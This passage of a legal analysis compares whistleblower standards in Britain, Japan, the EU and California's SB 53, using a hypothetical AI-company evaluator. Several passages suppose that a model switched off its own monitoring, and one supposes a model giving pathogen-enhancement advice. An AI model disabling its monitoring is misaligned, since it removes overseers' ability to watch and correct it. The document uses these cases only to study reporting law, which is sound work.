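If sincerity is the main issue, an employer has good reason to attack the employee's character and search her private messages for signs of doubt. An AI company may already have those messages, because employees often talk on the company's own chat system. Suppose the evaluator once joked to a friend at work that the model "just wants a day off". The company's lawyers could present the joke as proof that she never took the danger seriously. An employee who foresees this may stay silent, which is the problem the honest-belief standard was supposed to solve.

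But a reasonable-belief standard exposes employees to the same attack, because it too requires a sincere belief. Casper's complaint is strongest if the old Illinois phrase, "reasonable cause to believe", required only good grounds. An employee with convincing documents could then have won without the court examining what she actually believed. California's courts have rejected that reading of the same phrase in their own state's statute, and Illinois courts might have done so too.

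Casper may still be right that the attacks will become more common. Under the old standard, an employer could often win by arguing that the evidence was weak, so it had less need to call the employee a liar. Employees with weak evidence will probably face the worst attacks, but many of them would have lost under the old standard anyway. An employee with strong evidence has less to fear, since jurors who find a belief reasonable will usually accept that she held it.

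Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring the employer to prove dishonesty, as Connecticut's rule probably does. The company would still want to read the evaluator's messages, but an ambiguous joke would be much less likely to defeat her claim. Judges can also limit the search to messages about the report. Evidence that she resented her manager should count for little, because people can sincerely believe bad things about those they dislike. Such evidence would matter far more if "good faith" also required a proper motive, which the Illinois act does not rule out.

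## The case for also judging the employee's motive

Some lawmakers and judges have asked why the employee made the report, as well as whether she sincerely believed it. Employees normally owe their employer loyalty and must keep its secrets. Whistleblower law relaxes those duties because the public gains when people inside an organisation expose wrongdoing. On this view, protection is a privilege granted for the public's benefit, so an employee who reports mainly to enrich herself or hurt someone else has no claim to it.

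### Bargaining, rivals and copied files

Suppose a researcher at the evaluator's company has known for months that managers skipped a test required by the safety framework, but has said nothing. After the company refuses him a bonus, he offers to keep quiet in return for the money. When his manager refuses, he writes to the attorney general. His belief is sincere and reasonable, so it meets California's standard, even though he would have hidden the violation if the company had paid him.

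A poor performer could also report a violation to protect her job. If she expects to be fired and reports first, the timing may help her meet the contributing-factor test. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

AI developers have a further reason to worry, because a few files can contain years of research. An employee who plans to join a rival could copy training code, attach it to a complaint about a late filing, and call any lawsuit over the copying retaliation. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses this risk by protecting people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

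A motive test is a clumsy way to handle most of these problems. The company can discipline the researcher for demanding money, which may also be a crime, while the law still protects the true report he eventually made. A court can judge the copying of files by whether the employee needed them to show a violation, since he might need one test log but would almost never need the whole training code.

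The argument is stronger where a law protects threats as well as reports. Paragraph 15(e) of the Illinois Whistleblower Act covers an employee who "in good faith" threatens to disclose a violation of the state's AI act. If good faith there means only honesty, the researcher's demand for a bonus might qualify for protection. Requiring a proper motive would prevent that.

Britain's courts had to decide whether to protect an employee who had done nothing improper except report a colleague she hated.

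### Fiona Street's letters

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protected workers who reasonably believed that their information tended to show wrongdoing. For most kinds of disclosure it also required good faith, which it did not define.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Street v. Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2003) concerned an administrator at a non-profit advice centre that local councils helped fund. Mrs Street wrote to a council's treasurer, accusing her manager of keeping a secret account, among other things. She also showed her allegations to a councillor the centre had barred. Another councillor investigated, cleared the manager and called the allegations "mischief making". The centre dismissed her in January 2001.

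The tribunal that first heard her claim found that she reasonably believed her allegations were substantially true and that she met every other condition for protection except good faith. It concluded that personal antagonism towards her manager had motivated her. It also held against her that she had refused to cooperate with the investigation, although she refused only after sending her letters.

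Her lawyer argued on appeal that "good faith" meant only an honest intention. The appeal tribunal disagreed, seeing "nothing inconsistent" in a person who believes an allegation but promotes it out of antagonism. It relied on a 1972 judgment about industrial action, in which Lord Denning said that a bad purpose could make an otherwise lawful act unlawful.

The wording of the Act gave her lawyer's argument some support. For disclosures like hers, it separately required that the worker not act "for purposes of personal gain", a condition that would have been largely unnecessary if good faith already ruled out bad motives. This is not conclusive, because Parliament may have wanted to exclude anyone who sought a reward, even as a secondary motive.

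The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in July 2004, but said a worker would lose protection only if an ulterior motive was the predominant one, as the case digest *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers’ Centre* explains. The court recognised that whistleblowers often have mixed motives and said that the main one should be "to remedy the wrong", according to Personnel Today's *Court of Appeal makes motive paramount in whistleblowing cases* (2004). Personnel Today's *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2005) reported that Lord Justice Auld accepted that a resentful worker could still act in good faith.

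This limit is hard to apply. An evaluator who has spent a year losing arguments about safety tests will probably dislike the managers who overruled her. If she writes to a regulator, she may want both to stop a dangerous release and to embarrass them. She may not know which motive is stronger, and a tribunal would have to decide that from old emails and her manner when she testifies.

*Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust*, a 2010 appeal reported by Employment Cases Update, concerned a health service employee who lost protection for a letter alleging bullying because she had written it to undermine a manager. She complained that nobody had told her before the hearing that her good faith would be questioned. The appeal tribunal held that the hearing was fair because she had had a proper chance to answer the substance of the challenge to her good faith when it came up.

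Anna Myers of the Whistleblowing International Network later told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that good faith had become a bar to getting past "the first hurdle", and that the individual's motives "were what was on trial". Myers campaigns for whistleblowers, so her evidence is not neutral, but it fits what happened to Street and Meares.

### How Britain moved motive to the end of the case

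Pressure for change came partly from medicine. The Shipman Inquiry (2005) examined how a family doctor, Harold Shipman, had been able to murder more than 200 patients, and what might have led colleagues and others to raise concerns sooner. In its numbered recommendation, the inquiry said only that "consideration should be given" to amending the 1998 Act to provide "greater protection", though accounts of the later reform usually credit it with recommending that Parliament drop the good faith requirement. The government was not convinced that the Act needed to change.

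When Parliament did act, in 2013, it began with a different problem, which was that a complaint about any part of a worker's own contract could count as whistleblowing. The appeal tribunal had raised that possibility in *Parkins v Sodexho* in 2002, according to the government's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013). Ministers proposed that workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest. A separate page of the official notes, *Explanatory Notes Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013), gives unpaid holiday pay as an example of a purely personal matter that the new test would exclude.

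David Lewis, a professor of employment law, attacked this proposal in an open letter. Personnel Today's *‘Back door’ whistleblowing amendment will deter workers from reporting wrongdoing, expert claims* reported his view that workers would not know whether the law covered them. If the Act had kept its good faith requirement, workers would have faced two tests of public spirit.

The government then agreed to remove one of them. The parliamentary record, Hansard's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill Debate* (2013), shows Viscount Younger introducing an amendment so that a claim would no longer fail for lack of good faith. The changes took effect on June 25, 2013. If a worker did not act in good faith, a tribunal can now reduce her compensation by up to 25%, as Brightmine's *Whistleblowing rights amended* explains. Northern Ireland copied the arrangement in a 2016 act. The act's official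 notes, *Protected Disclosures*, refer to the courts' predominant-motive test to explain good faith.

Some employment specialists disliked the change. Sarah Hogg, a lawyer quoted in Brightmine's *Government amendment to whistleblowing legislation*, called it "counterintuitive". Eccleston (2013) reported a concern about it in *Whistleblowing amendment ‘could lead to a rise in spurious claims’*. But to be protected, a worker with a grudge still needed a reasonable belief in the wrongdoing, and now also a reasonable belief that the disclosure served the public interest.

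It was unclear at first whether the public-interest test would make motive relevant again. The Court of Appeal answered that question in *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017). Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of the estate agency Chestertons. According to Thompsons' *Disclosure of interests*, he alleged that senior managers were manipulating the company's accounts to benefit shareholders, which reduced commission for about 100 managers, including him. He had a financial interest in the matter, but the court held that the public interest did not have to be his predominant motive.

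The judges approved four factors for deciding whether a disclosure that also serves the worker's own interests is in the public interest. Employment Cases Update's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017) lists them as the number of people whose interests the disclosure served, the nature of those interests and how badly the wrongdoing affected them, the nature of the wrongdoing, and who the alleged wrongdoer was. All four concern the information, so a tribunal can apply them without deciding whether the worker was bitter.

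### What Britain's current test asks

Tribunals still confuse motive with belief. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), an accountant resented a subcontractor whom her firm had asked to check her work. She looked him up and told the firm that he was disqualified as a company director and did not belong to a professional accounting body. The firm dismissed her three days later.

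The first tribunal rejected her claim that she had made a protected disclosure because it found that she had acted in her own interests and wanted to make the subcontractor look bad. The appeal tribunal held that, even if her "sole motive was to discredit" him, the first tribunal should have decided whether she genuinely believed that the disclosure was in the public interest, and then whether that belief was reasonable for someone in her position. It sent that part of the case to a new tribunal.

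Bibescu still lost her claim for unfair dismissal. The firm had documented mistakes in her work for months, and the appeal tribunal upheld the finding that it fired her mainly for her performance and her inability to work with the subcontractor. This should reassure employers who fear that poor performers will make reports to protect their jobs, because a tribunal can reject such a claim based on why the company acted, without examining why the employee spoke. It should reassure them less in California, where the employer must meet a higher standard of proof.

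Believing that a whistleblower has bad motives also doesn't protect an employer. A south London hospital relied on that belief in the case of Dr Beatt, a cardiologist who had raised concerns about patient safety after a fatal operation. According to Freshfields' *Whistleblowers and ulterior motives*, the Court of Appeal held that what matters is whether the disclosure was in fact protected, whatever the employer believed about the whistleblower's motive. A motive test is therefore risky for employers too, because a tribunal may later disagree with a company that dismissed a whistleblower it thought was malicious.

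### Where motive still counts

International law gives some support to a motive test. Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption, adopted in 2003, asks states only to consider protecting anyone who reports corruption "in good faith and on reasonable grounds". The use of both phrases suggests that good faith requires something beyond reasonable grounds, but the treaty does not define good faith.

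The European Court of Human Rights treats motive as one of six factors when it decides whether punishing a whistleblower violated the right to free expression. It set out these factors in *Guja v Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, had given a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The court held that a disclosure made out of personal antagonism or for financial gain would not justify particularly strong protection. It accepted that Guja had acted in good faith and ruled in his favor.

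The European court kept motive on its list of factors in *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist confidential tax documents about its multinational clients. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000, although they accepted that he had not acted for profit or to harm his employer. The European court ruled for him. Since nobody had proved a bad motive in either case, neither decides what should happen to a spiteful employee with accurate information. Motive is only one factor in this test, so a bad motive might weaken her case without defeating it, whereas it defeated Street's claim.

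EU lawmakers treated motive as irrelevant in recital 32 of the Whistleblower Directive, but some national laws still require good faith. France's 2022 statute still defines a whistleblower as someone who reports in good faith and without direct financial reward. French labour judges have generally equated bad faith with knowing that an allegation is false, so the French requirement may amount to little more than honesty.

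Australia's 2019 reform of its corporate whistleblower law resembles Britain's. It replaced the good faith requirement with "reasonable grounds to suspect" misconduct and excluded most complaints that concern only the employee's own job. Both countries stopped requiring employees to be public-spirited and instead excluded subjects that seldom matter to the public.

American law on public transportation is harder to classify. govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* reproduces section 1142, which protects an employee's "lawful, good faith act" in providing information that she "reasonably believes" shows a violation of safety rules. Because a reasonable belief must already be honest, "good faith" seems to refer to motive. But the phrase also applies to other acts, such as testifying, for which the section requires no reasonable belief, so it could require honesty there and be redundant for reports.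 "Lawful" is more useful to an employer with secrets, because it can exclude an employee who broke the law to get the information, whatever her motive.

The same section protects an employee for "reporting a hazardous safety or security condition" without mentioning good faith. A bus mechanic who reports failing brakes to spite the depot manager would therefore have a strong claim to protection. Congress seems to have cared less about motive when passengers might be in immediate danger.

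### A resentful employee and a real danger

The mechanic's case illustrates the basic objection to a motive test. The brakes are just as likely to fail if the mechanic who reports them is spiteful. If the law lets the depot punish him, other mechanics who dislike their manager will keep quiet, and passengers will bear the risk. The same objection applies to a motive test for an evaluator who resents her manager and has found that a model can switch off its monitoring.

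Criminal law has never relied on informants being selfless. The legal scholar Peter Bowal points out that nobody would discount a report of rape because the victim was distraught and wanted the attacker punished. He also discusses a Canadian investigation of an alleged chocolate cartel, in which a competitor came forward seeking immunity. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. A government that offers such rewards can hardly ignore information because the informant wants money.

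Joe Friday, who received disclosures from Canadian public servants as the country's integrity commissioner, wanted to remove the good faith requirement from the law governing his office. He told members of parliament in another session (openparliament.ca) that a person who reported him might want him to "die a painful death", but all that would matter is whether he had abused public funds. His view carries some weight because his office would have had to deal with any malicious reports.

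This objection does not fully answer the argument about privilege. Someone can accept that regulators should investigate a spiteful report and still doubt that the spiteful employee deserves compensation. But the law protects her mainly to encourage other employees to report. They will see what happened to her and may not be sure how a tribunal would describe their own motives, so denying her protection would also discourage employees with good motives.

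British discrimination law offers one compromise, in which bad faith matters only if the allegation is false. A worker therefore keeps her protection if she tells the truth out of spite or makes an honest mistake. Even when the allegation is false, good faith is mainly about honesty. Taylor Wessing's *Saad v Southampton University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018) describes a case in which a tribunal applied the *Street* approach to a discrimination complaint. The appeal tribunal reversed that decision, holding that the primary question was whether the worker had acted honestly, although an ulterior motive might be relevant.

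Britain's 25% reduction is a better answer to the argument about privilege. If a tribunal awards a spiteful but well-informed evaluator £80,000, it can deduct up to £20,000 and still find that her employer broke the law. Willans' *The significance of good faith & public interest in whistleblowing claims* (2026) calls the reduction "a substantial financial deterrent". It deters much less than losing the whole claim would, and an employee who knows about it can at least predict the worst result.

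The reduction still gives the employer a reason to search the evaluator's messages for signs of malice. But the search can save the employer at most a quarter of the award, and the tribunal need not consider motive unless she has already won. California's AI law has no such reduction, so the researcher who tried to sell his silence could recover in full if the company punished him for the report and not for the demand.

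## The case for a stricter standard as the audience widens

The harm a false report does depends partly on who receives it. Suppose the evaluator says that a model switched off its own monitoring, but the real cause is a fault in the test software. If she tells only her manager, the company loses an afternoon of an engineer's time. If she tells the attorney general, the company may spend months answering questions. If she tells a newspaper, customers may leave before anyone finds the fault, and a correction may not bring them back. Some lawmakers have concluded that an employee should need better grounds as the audience widens.

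Suppose a true warning would prevent $100 million in damage, while a false one would cost $1 million if made inside the company and $100 million if made to the press. On average, telling the company is worthwhile if the warning has more than about a 1% chance of being true, but telling the press is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. Legal standards don't use percentages, but a law follows the same reasoning if it protects people who report suspicions inside the company and requires solid grounds for reports outside it.

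By the same calculation, if a true warning would prevent $10 billion in damage, telling the press is worthwhile when the warning has about a 1% chance of being true. The case for a stricter external standard is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that the state AI laws cover. An employee may also report externally because her managers ignored her, and then the external report can do good that another internal one can't.

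A stricter belief standard also does not prevent the harm that true reports can do. If an employee gives a newspaper a log containing a model's instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, the disclosure does more damage when the instructions are correct. Disclosing trade secrets also does more damage when the information is accurate. To prevent this harm, lawmakers need rules about what an employee may disclose and to whom. Britain and Japan have both combined such rules with their belief standards.

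### Britain: from "tends to show" to "substantially true"

Under Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996*, every disclosure must first satisfy section 43B. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information "tends to show" one of several wrongs, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to anyone's health or safety. The wrong may have already happened or only be likely.

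Section 43C adds no further condition for a report to the employer. The evaluator's ambiguous logs would probably be enough, because a reasonable colleague could think they tend to show a likely danger to somebody. Section 43D also adds no further condition for what she tells a lawyer while seeking legal advice.

Section 43F covers reports to regulators on an official list, each responsible for certain subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that her concern falls within the regulator's subjects and that the information "and any allegation contained in it, are substantially true".

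As under the EU directive, the wording of the evaluator's report can therefore decide her case. Her logs would support a statement that the monitoring stopped for an unknown reason, but probably not an allegation that the model stopped it deliberately. An employee with partial evidence can still go to a regulator early, as long as she doesn't claim more than she knows.

Section 43G applies to most other recipients, including journalists. It would also apply to a government office that is not on the list for her subject. She must still reasonably believe that the report is substantially true, and she must not make it for personal gain. She must also meet one of three conditions:

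- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports internally or to a listed regulator.
- No listed regulator covers the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer is likely to hide or destroy evidence if she reports internally.
- She has already given substantially the same information to her employer or a listed regulator.

Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers who received it, how serious the problem is, whether the problem is continuing, and whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else. This test addresses some of the harm that true reports can do. For example, a tribunal could decide that it was reasonable to tell a journalist that a model gives advice on pathogens, but unreasonable to give the journalist the advice itself.

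In Britain, section 43H removes the three conditions when the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature", but the worker must still reasonably believe that her report is substantially true. The section doesn't mention her belief about how serious the failure is. Read literally, it would not protect an evaluator who reasonably but mistakenly thought a failure was exceptionally serious.

### Japan: honest belief inside the company

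Japan's law, which took effect in April 2006, goes further than Britain's in protecting internal reports. Lawmakers modelled it mainly on the British system, according to Iwasaki (2023) in *Whistleblowers as Defenders of Human Rights*. They thought organisations should solve their own problems where possible, largely because a false report to outsiders such as the press would damage an organisation's reputation unnecessarily.

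Japan's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), in Japanese Law Translation's English text, covers an employee who reports internally if she "considers that a reportable fact has occurred, or is about to occur". She does not need reasonable grounds. An evaluator who rejected an engineer's explanation of the fault would be protected if she was sincere and had no wrongful purpose. But "reportable facts" are limited to matters such as crimes and finable offences under listed laws, so a danger that breaks none of those laws doesn't count.

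At first, an employee who reported to a government authority always needed "reasonable grounds to believe" to be protected. Under an amendment passed in 2020 and in force since June 2022, an honest belief is also enough if she submits a document with her name and address, what happened, why she thinks so, and why the authority should act. The authority can then judge her reasons for itself and ask her questions. This easier standard isn't available to company officers or to employees who want to stay anonymous to the authority.

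An employee who reports to the media or another outside recipient needs reasonable grounds and one of six further justifications. For example, she may reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, she may have reported internally in writing and heard nothing about an investigation for 20 days, or someone's life may be in imminent danger. The recipient must need to know to prevent the harm or stop it spreading. The act also excludes anyone likely to damage the company's legitimate competitive interests, so she could perhaps go to a newspaper but not to a rival AI developer.

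The 2020 amendment also required companies with more than 300 workers to set up internal reporting systems. Further amendments, passed in 2025, took effect on December 1, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). They left the belief standards in place but strengthened the protection. If a company dismisses or disciplines an employee within a year of her report, courts now presume that the report was the reason. DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations* adds that companies can be fined up to 30 million yen for such retaliation and may not try to identify a whistleblower without justification.

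The table compares these two systems with California's SB 53.

| Recipient | Britain | Japan | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Reasonable belief that the information tends to show a wrong | Honest belief | Reasonable cause to believe; good faith is enough to use the anonymous channel, but not for protection |
| Regulator or other authority | Also a reasonable belief that the report is substantially true | Reasonable grounds, or honest belief with a document that names the employee and gives reasons | Reasonable cause to believe |
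| Press or public | Also no personal gain, a reasonable disclosure, and either a further condition or an exceptionally serious failure | Reasonable grounds and a further justification | No express protection |

### Two readings of California's split

California's SB 53 resembles the graduated systems of Britain and Japan in setting a lower standard for an anonymous internal report, but meeting that standard only entitles an employee to use the reporting channel. In Britain and Japan, an employee who meets the standard for her audience is protected from retaliation.

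One explanation is careless drafting. Lawmakers may have taken one phrase from California's general whistleblower statute and the other from another source, without noticing that the combination left some users of the channel unprotected.

The other reading is that lawmakers deliberately invited employees to report suspicions. On this view, the company should hear about weak evidence because it can check it, and anonymity protects the employee because a company can't punish someone it can't identify. Lawmakers could then have reserved the right to sue for employees with better grounds. But companies will sometimes work out who made a report, and an employee who knows that may not report a suspicion.

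### What the legislative record supports

The best evidence comes from *SB 1047*, an earlier California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill required an employee to have reasonable cause for a report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and good faith for an anonymous report to the developer.

SB 1047 seems to have been written on the assumption that it would protect anonymous reports too. The bill called the channel a process "for making protected disclosures" and promised contractors' employees "the same anonymity and protections against retaliation" as the developer's own staff. But its ban on retaliation mentioned only reports to the two state offices, so the gap may already have existed in 2024.

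LegiPlex (2025) shows that an early version of SB 53 already used both phrases. By the end of March 2025, the bill's ban on retaliation also covered reports to colleagues with authority to investigate, which brought internal reports under the reasonable-cause standard. The anonymous channel kept the good-faith standard from the older bill, though SB 53 no longer described reports made through it as protected disclosures.

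Lawmakers' analyses do not explain the difference. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) set out both standards, but its summary described the channel as for "anonymous disclosures of this sort", as if both rules covered the same reports. It also quoted a letter from the bill's sponsors, who said an anonymous process would encourage employees to report safety problems without involving the government. That gives some support to the idea of a deliberate invitation, but the sponsors didn't say in the letter that the channel should accept weaker evidence. They also wanted "essentially the same protections" that employees already had when reporting violations, which probably explains the reasonable-cause standard.

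In June 2025, a working group that Newsom had appointed after his veto suggested that protections might "draw upon notions of 'good faith' reporting". SB 53 already contained the phrase, so the group can't have been its source. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the sponsors later said the bill mirrored the group's recommendation. But their example was protection for reports to government authorities, which require reasonable cause. The sponsors either missed the difference between the two standards or thought it unimportant.

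A final analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), said the bill took the group's whistleblower recommendations "into account". The analysis left the merits of the whistleblower section to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, whose own analysis is the most likely place to find an explanation.

AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* recommended that lawmakers explicitly protect good-faith reports, "going further than 'reasonable cause'", even if the risk later proved to be below the law's threshold. The final law doesn't include this protection, possibly in part because of private negotiations. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that Wiener could not recall the details behind the late amendments, and that the Senate Rules Committee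 released no direct communications with his office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said companies feared that too many people might use the protections unfairly. But those amendments came in September, months after both standards were in the bill, so they did not create the split between them.

The drafters of SB 1047 probably set a lower standard for the channel deliberately, but the lack of protection for its users was probably an oversight that Wiener and his colleagues carried into SB 53.

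### Three ways to repair SB 53

The first repair would protect every good-faith use of the channel. Lawmakers could add this sentence to subdivision (e):

> A large frontier developer shall not retaliate against a covered employee for a disclosure that this subdivision permits. "Good faith" means an honest belief, whatever the employee's motive.

This would close the gap and make SB 53 a graduated system like Japan's. The definition would also spare California the arguments over motive that Britain had. LawAI cites the federal rail safety law and the Illinois Whistleblower Act as precedents for a good-faith standard. But the sentence would create a new inconsistency, because the evaluator would be protected if she reported a weakly supported suspicion through the anonymous form, yet would risk her job by telling her manager the same thing. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to extend the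 good-faith standard to reports made to managers and to colleagues who can investigate.

The second repair would use "reasonable cause" for both purposes. Lawmakers would replace "believes in good faith" in subdivision (e)(1) with:

> has reasonable cause to believe

Everyone entitled to use the channel would then also meet the belief standard for protection. But the change would do this by narrowing the channel, without protecting any more employees. In practice it might not keep many reports out, since a company can't judge whether an anonymous person's belief is reasonable without reading the report. It would mostly affect the notices that tell employees their rights, and employees who doubted their own evidence might decide not to report.

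The third repair would exclude only reports that the employee knows to be false:

> A large frontier developer shall not retaliate against a covered employee for a disclosure through this process unless the employee knew that the information, or an allegation in it, was false.

Lawmakers would also have to replace the good-faith condition for using the channel, or this protection would cover people whom the law did not allow to use the channel. The words "or an allegation in it", adapted from the British act, matter because an employee could attach a genuine log to an accusation she had invented. Like Connecticut's general statute, this change would protect employees who report mere suspicions and would probably make the company prove that the employee had lied. It would also protect people who pass on rumours, but the rumours would stay inside the company, whereas Connecticut's rule covers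 reports to public bodies.

None of these changes would stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. California could add a ban like Japan's to any of them.

### Confusion and pressure to tell the company first

An employee under a graduated system has to know which standard applies before she sends a disclosure. The evaluator's email to her manager might be protected in Britain, but lose that protection if she copied in a regulator and had overstated what the logs showed. She may not have a lawyer, and she is unlikely to be thinking about the difference between "tends to show" and "substantially true" as she writes.

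Business groups made a related complaint about SB 53, warning in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that special whistleblower rules for one industry risked "confusion and inconsistency". But SB 53 already has two standards, and an employee who reads that good faith is enough to use the channel may wrongly assume it is also enough for protection. A rule requiring better evidence as the audience widens is at least easy to remember.

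The more serious objection is that a graduated system steers employees with weak evidence towards the company, which may be the source of the problem. The company can then hide documents, or release the model while it investigates. New York generally requires employees to tell the company before a regulator. Britain and Japan don't require this of ordinary employees, but both make the internal report the safer choice.

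That choice helps little if companies ignore reports. In a 2016 government survey that Iwasaki describes, 51.8% of 197 Japanese workers who had reported misconduct said that no investigation or no corrective action followed. The survey predates the 2020 amendment, which required larger companies to have proper reporting systems and made it easier to report to an authority. Japanese lawmakers evidently thought the original gap between the standards for reporting to the company and to an authority was too wide.

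California could avoid much of this pressure by lowering the standard for internal reports and keeping the current one for reports to the attorney general, as the first and third repairs do. An employee with reasonable cause could still report directly to the attorney general, which LawAI counts among SB 53's strengths. An employee with only a suspicion would gain protection for reporting internally.

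The argument for a stricter standard is also much weaker for regulators than for the press. A regulator can check a claim before acting on it and can usually keep it confidential. SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports to the attorney general from public records requests, although LawAI notes that it doesn't require the attorney general to keep them confidential. A newspaper can check a claim too, but nobody can take back a mistake or a dangerous technical detail once it is published. That justifies stricter conditions for going to the press, but it doesn't justify SB 53's lack of any express protection for public disclosures, even those about imminent danger.

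## Whether early warnings about AI can meet a reasonableness test

An employee who warns early about an AI system can usually say only that people might be hurt. Some critics think SB 53 therefore fails to protect most early warnings. Tracy Rosenberg of the oversight group Oakland Privacy told Winshell that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball", because they would have to show that the problem would cause the required amount of damage. Senator Wiener told Winshell that he thought the law protected reports made "before or after" the harm.

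Wiener's position is closer to the text, but the evaluator must still have reasonable grounds for several beliefs at once, some much harder to support than others.

### The layers of SB 53's danger clause

Under section 1107.1(a), an employee who reports a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of a very large harm.

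The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind. Under the definition that Public.Law reproduces, the developer's work on the model need only "materially contribute" to this harm. The evaluator can therefore report a model that would help a human attacker, even though the attacker would cause the harm directly.

Section 1107 does not define a "foreseeable" or "material" risk. In ordinary English, a risk is foreseeable if a sensible person could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to matter. Both words describe a chance of harm. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still created a material risk, and so has a company that releases a model with a faulty safeguard, even if no harm results.

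The danger must also be "specific" and "substantial." "Substantial" probably adds little, since a material risk of more than 50 deaths is hardly trivial, but "specific" adds more. An evaluator who writes that advanced AI could kill millions has not identified a specific danger, while one who names the model, the safeguard and how the safeguard fails probably has.

The words "public health or safety" could cause trouble for an employee who relies on the $1 billion threshold. Suppose a model might steal $2 billion from bank accounts without human oversight. This risk would count as catastrophic because the definition includes theft. But the company could argue that lost money does not endanger anyone's health or safety, so she should also explain how people could be hurt.

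The word "risk" allows for any uncertainty the evaluator may have about whether the harm will happen, and "reasonable cause to believe" allows for uncertainty about whether she has judged the risk correctly.

The law's danger clause refers to catastrophic risk, which can exist before anyone is hurt. Winshell reads the law more strictly, reporting that three of the four kinds of safety problem an employee may report require an injury or death that has already occurred. This seems to be a misreading, because those four kinds are the critical safety incidents, which the law uses to define who is a covered employee.

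### A one-in-200 chance of disaster

The numbers in this example are invented. The evaluator thinks a safeguard on a new model has a 10% chance of failing during the model's first year of use. If it fails, she thinks there is a 5% chance that more than 50 people will die in a single incident. Assuming that no such incident could happen while the safeguard works, the joint probability is:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

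That is one chance in 200. If the incident killed 51 people, the smallest number above the threshold, the expected harm would be 0.005 × 51, or about a quarter of a death. If it killed 10,000, the expected harm would be 50 deaths.

The strictest reading of the clause requires her to believe that the deaths are more likely than not. Her estimate is a hundred times too low for that, and even if the safeguard were certain to fail, the chance would be only 5%. Rosenberg's "crystal ball" comes close to this reading, but the wording does not support it, because a risk is something that may not happen. "More likely than not" is, however, the ordinary standard of proof, so jurors would have to find it more likely than not that she reasonably believed there was a material risk.

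On the most generous reading, any foreseeable risk is enough. She would then qualify easily, but so would someone who put the chance at one in a billion, and the word "material" would have no effect.

The text most naturally means that the risk must be large enough to matter. On that reading she should probably be protected, because a sensible company would not ignore a 0.5% chance of killing more than 50 people, particularly if it could repair the safeguard in a week. If it released ten models with independent risks of this size, the chance of at least one such disaster would be almost 5%. But no court has said how small a material risk can be, and a judge might think 0.5% is too low.

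Expected harm can't determine whether a risk meets the definition, because the definition sets a minimum size for the harm. A 50% chance of killing exactly 40 people and injuring nobody else has an expected harm of 20 deaths. That is nearly 80 times the expected harm in the 51-death case, yet the risk falls outside the definition.

Her estimates are also rough. If she put the safeguard's chance of failure at 2% to 30%, and the chance of mass deaths after a failure at 1% to 20%, the joint probability would range from 0.02% to 6%. She needs good enough grounds that a reasonable evaluator could believe the risk was material, but she does not have to prove which figure is right.

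### Likelihood, timing and severity

California's phrase "specific and substantial danger" uses the same adjectives as the law for federal employees, in reverse order, so California judges may look to federal cases for guidance. The leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit's second ruling on Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief who told a newspaper that staff shortages were endangering the public.

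The Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, when it might happen, and how serious it would be. It had introduced these three factors two years earlier in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), where it said that the law should not protect a disclosure if harm could follow only "under speculative or improbable conditions". Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.

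Chambers had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. In 2010 the court held that the law protected this statement because traffic accidents are serious, she had given a specific cause, and the harm was certain, having already begun. Her remark that she had asked for another $8 million was not protected, because it did not describe a danger. In January 2011 the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the government to give Chambers her job back, according to JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011).

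Severity should be the easiest factor for most AI warnings to satisfy. In a case about poor security at a hospital, the Merit Systems Protection Board held that the prospect of bodily injury to staff was serious enough, and that harm is far below SB 53's threshold. How soon the harm might occur depends on the warning. A fault in a model that the company will release next week is much closer to the parkway case than a prediction about what models might do in ten years.

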